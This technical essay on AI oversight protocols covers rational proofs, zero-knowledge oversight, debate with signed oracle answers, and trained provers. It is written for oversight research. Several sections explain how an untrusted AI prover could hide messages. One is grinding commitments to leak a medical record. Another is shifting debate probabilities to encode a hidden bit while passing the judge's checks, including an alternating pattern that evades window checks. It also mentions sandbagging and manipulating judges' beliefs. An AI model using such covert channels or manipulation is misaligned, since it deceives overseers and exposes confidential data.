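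Training affects only completeness, which is how often the model finds a correct answer and a valid proof. It can't affect soundness, which depends only on the verifier's arithmetic. The soundness error here is 0, and it stays 0 however many sessions take place and whatever the model learns from them. If the model deliberately underperformed, it would produce fewer proofs, so the overseer would lose some useful answers but accept no false ones. Guessing without a valid proof earns the model no reward.

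Campanelli and Gennaro's condition gives the largest soundness error a checker can have and still discourage guessing. If a guess takes a hundredth of the honest effort, the error must be about 1% or less. An overseer who also wants few false answers over a million sessions needs a much smaller error, because the bound k·s still applies.

Such checkers exist only for tasks with an exact definition of correctness, such as finding common divisors. In debate, even a judge who never makes a mistake provides soundness only if the opponent is honest, and developers rely on the reward to make the opponent honest. Part of debate's guarantee therefore depends on the same assumption as a rational proof, that a model will do whatever earns the most reward. The judge cannot tell from the transcript whether the opponent is honest, because an opponent who has found no flaw and one who is hiding a flaw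 may write the same thing.

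## Debates that must keep data confidential

It usually does no harm if a judge learns more from an oversight session than whether the claim is true, but it can when the AI system's answer depends on data the judge has no right to see. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives two examples. In one, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that he is fit to work at heights. His employer needs to know that the conclusion is correct, but confirming it takes a physician's judgment of the records. In the other, a company has used AI to design a drug molecule and wants a prospective partner to believe that it has certain properties. With a sample, the partner could run the laboratory tests, but could also recover the molecule's structure, which is a trade secret.

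In both cases the AI system is the prover, the confidential data are the witness w, and the physician or the laboratory is the oracle f. The claim is that there is a w for which

D^f(x, w) = 1

Here x is the published conclusion, together with something that identifies the person or molecule, and D is a procedure that checks the conclusion by querying the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether the prover can convince the verifier that the conclusion passes this check without revealing anything else about w. They allow the check to be slow, since an employer might accept that to protect the records, but they prove that no method works for every such procedure.

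### Why the verifier has to ask about the secret

The proof uses a random oracle, a function whose answers are random strings, fixed once and for all. Picture the answers as a table with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, in which every entry is an independent random bit. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and a 0 means that the molecule passed. The claim is that some row consists entirely of zeros, and the witness is the label of such a row:

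f(w, i) = 0 for every i from 1 to m

Anyone who knows w can confirm with m questions that the table has an all-zero row. If m is 100, someone who reads a billion rows without knowing w has less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding such a row. A table has one all-zero row on average, but about 37% of tables have none, and for those the claim is false.

Suppose a protocol handles this claim correctly, and take a table with no all-zero row. A cheating prover picks a row w at random and runs the honest prover's program with w as its witness. She replaces the oracle's answers about row w with zeros, so the program sends the messages it would send if row w really were all zeros. The verifier queries the real oracle. As long as he doesn't query row w, he sees exactly what he would see in an honest session on the same table with row w set to zeros. Completeness requires him to accept in the honest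 session, and soundness requires him to reject in the dishonest one.

He can do both only by reading row w, and he can't ask about a row without naming it. In an honest session, the verifier therefore ends up with the witness. Let α be the completeness error, β the soundness error, and ε the probability that someone with the verifier's records can name a valid witness. Then, for large m,

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)^(2ᵐ) > 0.36

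If both errors are 1%, ε is at least 34%. This is a share of all random tables, but the proof counts only those with exactly one all-zero row, about 37% of the total. For these tables, the records reveal the witness more than nine times out of ten.

The theorem rules out even witness hiding, a weaker guarantee than zero-knowledge that lets the verifier learn much about w as long as he can't name a complete witness. But it is a worst-case result about a computation in which the test results follow no pattern and nobody can check a result without submitting the whole structure. Real laboratory results for similar molecules tend to be similar, and some checks don't require asking the oracle a confidential question. Privacy may therefore be possible for a particular task, but the designer has to prove it for that task. The spot-checks of Chen and colleagues would not keep the data confidential,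 because the verifier opens random entries in the prover's list of questions, and a single question about whether a molecule binds to its target contains the molecule's structure.

### Why an opponent doesn't help

Chiesa and colleagues show that adding a second debater doesn't help with privacy, although it does let a judge check long oracle computations with little work. If both debaters know w, a dishonest one can show it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, w has to stay hidden from Bob and the judge together, because they might cooperate. At a minimum, Bob and the judge shouldn't be able to recover w by pooling what they saw, provided both followed the rules.

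Even this is impossible for the table. Bob and the judge can be merged into one verifier that runs both of their programs and exchanges messages with Alice. An honest Alice convinces this verifier of a true claim because she wins against every Bob, and a dishonest Alice can't convince it of a false one because the honest Bob defeats her. The verifier knows exactly what Bob and the judge know together, so a debate that hid w would give a single-prover protocol that hid w, which the table rules out. The merged verifier has to run the honest Bob, so the result doesn't cover debates in which the honest Bob needs more than polynomial time. It does cover debates in which Bob is a trained model.

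Privacy also makes an opponent much less useful. If Bob hasn't seen the medical records, he will find it hard to tell which of the physician's answers Alice has misreported.

### Answers that carry a signature

The impossibility proof depends on the verifier being able to check an oracle answer only by asking the question himself. Chiesa and colleagues remove this limitation by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. When someone asks q, the signed oracle returns the answer a = f(q) and a signature σ on the pair (q, a).

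The prover could run D, collect the signed answers and send the whole record. The verifier could then check the signatures without questioning the oracle, but he would also read the prover's questions, which may contain the secret. The prover therefore keeps the record to herself and proves in zero-knowledge that she has a w and a list of signed answers such that

- D accepts w when it receives these answers
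- every signature is valid.

Checking this statement doesn't involve the oracle, and cryptographers have long had zero-knowledge protocols for such statements. The protocol that Chiesa and colleagues use assumes only collision-resistant hash functions, which reduce a text to a short fingerprint, and nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint. The protocol also guarantees that a prover who convinces the verifier has such a record. If the claim is false, the record must contain a signature on an answer that the oracle never gave, and forging one is infeasible.

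A cheating prover may succeed in a single run up to three quarters of the time. Her chance of succeeding in all of 128 sequential runs is at most about 10⁻¹⁶. The verifier contacts the oracle only once, to get the public key, and his work grows slowly with the length of D.

The scheme depends on trusting the signer. The physician, the laboratory, or the trusted hardware that would sign for a database or a model sees every question. The signer has to keep the questions and the key private and sign only genuine answers. The scheme does not need an honest opponent, as debate does, or a computation that tolerates wrong answers, as the protocols of Chen and colleagues do. The signature shows that the physician gave the answer, but she may still be wrong.

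The theorem also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the signer reuses the old signature when a question is repeated. People are less consistent. Suppose a physician wrongly passes an unfit employee 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. A prover who could ask her about the case 22 times would have a 90% chance of getting at least one favourable signature, and could discard the rest. To prevent this, the signer would have to keep a list of past questions, and D would have to fix their wording.

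### Several sessions about one secret

Chiesa and colleagues define zero-knowledge for one session. Their definition lets the verifier start with auxiliary input, and the simulator rewinds the verifier. This is enough for sequential composition, which they use when they repeat the basic protocol. They claim nothing for parallel or concurrent sessions, so the classical failure applies directly. A protocol can satisfy their definition and still leak its secret to a verifier with two sessions open, as the keyed-function protocol does.

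Overlapping sessions would be normal in the drug example, since a company might present one molecule to several prospective partners in the same week, and two of them might be working together. The simulator for the basic protocol has to guess which check the verifier will ask for, so the number of attempts it needs multiplies with each parallel session, as it does for the early three-message proofs. The proof therefore no longer shows that the protocol is safe, though the protocol may not leak.

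Witness indistinguishability, a weaker guarantee than zero-knowledge, does survive when many sessions run concurrently. It means that the verifier can't tell which of several valid witnesses the prover used. Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir introduced it in 1990. Every zero-knowledge protocol has this property, because the simulated conversation doesn't depend on the witness. The proof for concurrent sessions changes the witness in one session at a time. The verifier couldn't detect any single change even if he ran all the other sessions himself using their witnesses, so he can't detect all the changes together. This proof doesn't require simulating all the sessions at once, which is the step that fails for zero-knowledge.

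Witness indistinguishability may protect little, however. If x identifies one molecule, there may be only one valid structure, and a prover who openly sent it would not violate the definition. If ten molecules fit, the verifier can't tell which one the company has, but he may learn everything the ten have in common. Designers get round this by deliberately adding a second possible witness, such as the matching numbers in Richardson and Kilian's protocol. Since the signed-answer claim is an ordinary statement with no oracle in it, a company should be able to prove it with a protocol of that kind, though this would take more rounds.

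No protocol can hide what the claims themselves reveal. If a company answers thirty yes-or-no questions about its secret molecule, and each answer halves the number of molecules that fit, its partner can narrow a billion candidates to about one. The company therefore has to limit how many claims it proves about the molecule.

### Hidden messages in a winning debate

Zero-knowledge protects a prover who follows the protocol. In the examples, the employee or the company needs the protection, and the prover is an AI system that may not be trustworthy. If the model carried out the signed-answer proof itself, it could try about 1,000 random strings for each commitment until the commitment began with ten bits of its choice. Over 128 runs, it could leak 1,280 bits of the medical record to anyone who knew where to look. The owner of the data can prevent this by having ordinary software carry out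 the proof after the model has reached its conclusion. This does not work for debate, because the model has to write the arguments.

Holland and colleagues studied how much a debater can convey in this way without losing. In their example, Alice can win a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody has asked about the cause. A correct answer can reveal extra information even if nobody has manipulated it. Suppose a program searches a list at random for a marked entry, and three quarters of the marked entries are in one half. The entry it finds is in that half with probability 3/4, so a reader who sees only this answer learns something about where the others are. The program could also send a message on purpose by searching one half more often, and every answer would still be correct.

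Their main result concerns the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which Alice states a probability for each of T steps and Bob may abort. An honest Alice runs each step R times and reports the average, p̄. To convey a hidden bit Q, which is either 1 or −1, she instead reports

p̂ = p̄ + Δ·Q

cut off at 0 and 1. Bob makes his own estimate and aborts if the two differ by at least 1/(2d), where d is 150K rounded up and K measures the task's sensitivity to errors. If Δ is below 1/(16d) and R is large enough, he will almost never abort. Let y be the probability that the task itself ends in "yes". Alice then wins with a probability between

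(y − 1/100) · 299/300 and y + 1/100 + 1/300

With K = 1, Δ can be almost 1/2,400. If y is 75%, she wins about 74% to 76% of the time, whichever message she sends.

The information that the transcript gives about Q is at least a constant times

h · min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the uncertainty about Q at the start, in bits. The amount grows linearly with the number of rounds until it levels off. (The paper's discussion section has Δ in place of Δ², but the theorem proves only the smaller amount.) Suppose every step is a fair coin toss and Δ is just under 1/2,400. Over a million steps, Q shifts the expected number of ones by about 417 in one direction or the other, while chance typically moves it by about 500. A reader who knows the scheme can guess Q correctly about 80% of the time. After 5.8 million steps, he is right about 98% of the time, although every probability that Alice stated was accurate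 enough to pass the judge's test.

An abort can reveal more than a finished debate, because it shows the judge the probability that Alice reported. Her unshifted estimate is a multiple of 1/R, so someone who knows R and Δ can usually tell which way she shifted it. Large shifts are risky for her, because Bob will very probably notice a shift well above 1/(2d) in the first round.

### Checking a window of reports

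Bob can't object to such small shifts one at a time. Holland and colleagues therefore also let him challenge the average over the last W steps. The judge collects human answers for each of these steps, which gives him an estimate p̂ᴼ to compare with Alice's report, and he rules against her if

|(1/W) · Σ (p̂ − p̂ᴼ)| ≥ 1/(4d√W)

Averaging over a longer window exposes a smaller constant shift, because random errors largely cancel and the shift remains. If Alice shifts every report by at least 1/(d√W), she wins at most one debate in 150. An honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 3/5 of debates.

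The check needs no extra samples from the debaters, but the judge needs 192·d²·ln(100W) human answers for every step in the window. Catching a shift of 1/2,400 when K = 1 requires W = 256 and about 11 billion answers, compared with nearly 20 million for one disputed step. As with the original protocol, better constants would reduce these figures.

Shifts smaller than 1/(d√W) can escape the check and still convey information on the order of T/(d²W), so the window has to grow with the length of the debate to keep the leak small. Alice can also change her pattern by raising the odd-numbered reports and lowering the even-numbered ones when Q = 1, and doing the opposite when Q = −1. The shifts then cancel in any window of even length, but a reader who compares odd and even steps learns as much as before. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the constant shift they analysed.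 They prove theorems but report no experiments on trained models, and their theorem about the amount of information assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

Showing the judge less would take fewer resources. In this protocol he needs only the final bit or, after an abort, the disputed step and the earlier steps it depends on. Holland and colleagues mention restricting access to transcripts as one option, but say its effects on correctness and disclosure need a separate analysis. Transcripts that developers keep for audits would still contain the message.

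### Training a prover to reveal less

Developers could also penalise leaks during training. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the prover–verifier games of Anil and colleagues, in which the prover sends one message, to conversations in which the verifier can ask questions. In theory, this lets the learned protocols handle every problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with a second prover.

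The zero-knowledge version adds two more players. The first is another verifier, which learns to draw conversations out of the prover that are hard to imitate. The second is a simulator, which learns to imitate them without contact with the prover. It knows only the input and the correct answer. The gap between real and simulated conversations is

max over x of ½ · Σₘ |Pr(real conversation = m) − Pr(simulated conversation = m)|

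The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no conversation in common. The extra verifier is rewarded for increasing this distance, the simulator is rewarded for reducing it, and the prover receives a penalty that grows with it. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a problem has a zero-knowledge proof, then the prover and verifier at an approximate equilibrium of this game form a zero-knowledge proof for it.

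For the table with an all-zero row, no such proof exists, so training could only trade privacy against correct verdicts. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of zero-knowledge also doesn't cover verifiers with prior information, so the guarantee can fail even when sessions run one after another. The measured gap depends on how well each player has learned its task. A weak extra verifier makes a leaky prover look safe, and a weak simulator makes a safe prover look leaky. With language models, the formula would also treat a harmless paraphrase as a different conversation.

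The main text reports a privacy experiment only for a puzzle about small graphs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Neural networks had to recognise isomorphic graphs in a synthetic set of 10,000 graphs with about ten points each, and the researchers limited what the verifier could work out alone. A verifier that could question a single prover could pick a point in one graph and ask for the matching point in the other. It learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The verifiers in debate, in the one-message game and in the version with two provers did not improve. When the researchers increased the weight of the privacy penalty, the gap between real and simulated conversations tended to shrink, though not steadily.

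In a larger experiment, GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier and had to decide whether Python programs met their specifications, with GPT-4o as the prover. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a bug into half the programs, changing a median of seven characters. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned both models on their earlier conversations. Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Those in which the verifier questioned one or two provers improved most, by around 11%.

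Average accuracy is a poor measure of soundness, so the researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. The protocol with two provers did best. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct answers during training improved every protocol on this measure, and debate did particularly well. Ten runs can show that a verifier consistently fails on a program, but not how it would perform against a prover that had trained for longer or searched for its weaknesses.

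### What a judge absorbs besides facts

A conversation can satisfy the zero-knowledge definition and still change the judge's mind. The definition concerns what he could have computed alone, and an argument he could have written himself can still persuade him. Holland and colleagues mention a variant of their model in which Alice secretly aims to move the judge's beliefs on a side issue towards a target. They also cite work by Hu and colleagues in which language models manipulated beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

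Training against a judge may strengthen this effect. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their kind of training teaches a prover to mislead a verifier, and that this skill could be used on people. They think this concern grows more important as AI systems become more capable. Neither they nor Holland and colleagues measured how far a person's views shift as a side effect of judging a debate.

The opponent does little to prevent this. Bob earns his reward by winning the dispute, so he has no reason to correct an impression that doesn't affect the outcome. If he is a copy of Alice and shares her side aim, both may push the judge in the same direction. A human judge also carries the changed impression into his next debate. Developers could measure the effect by asking human judges, before and after a month of judging, about topics that the debates did not dispute. They could then compare judges who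 read whole transcripts with judges who saw only the disputed step.
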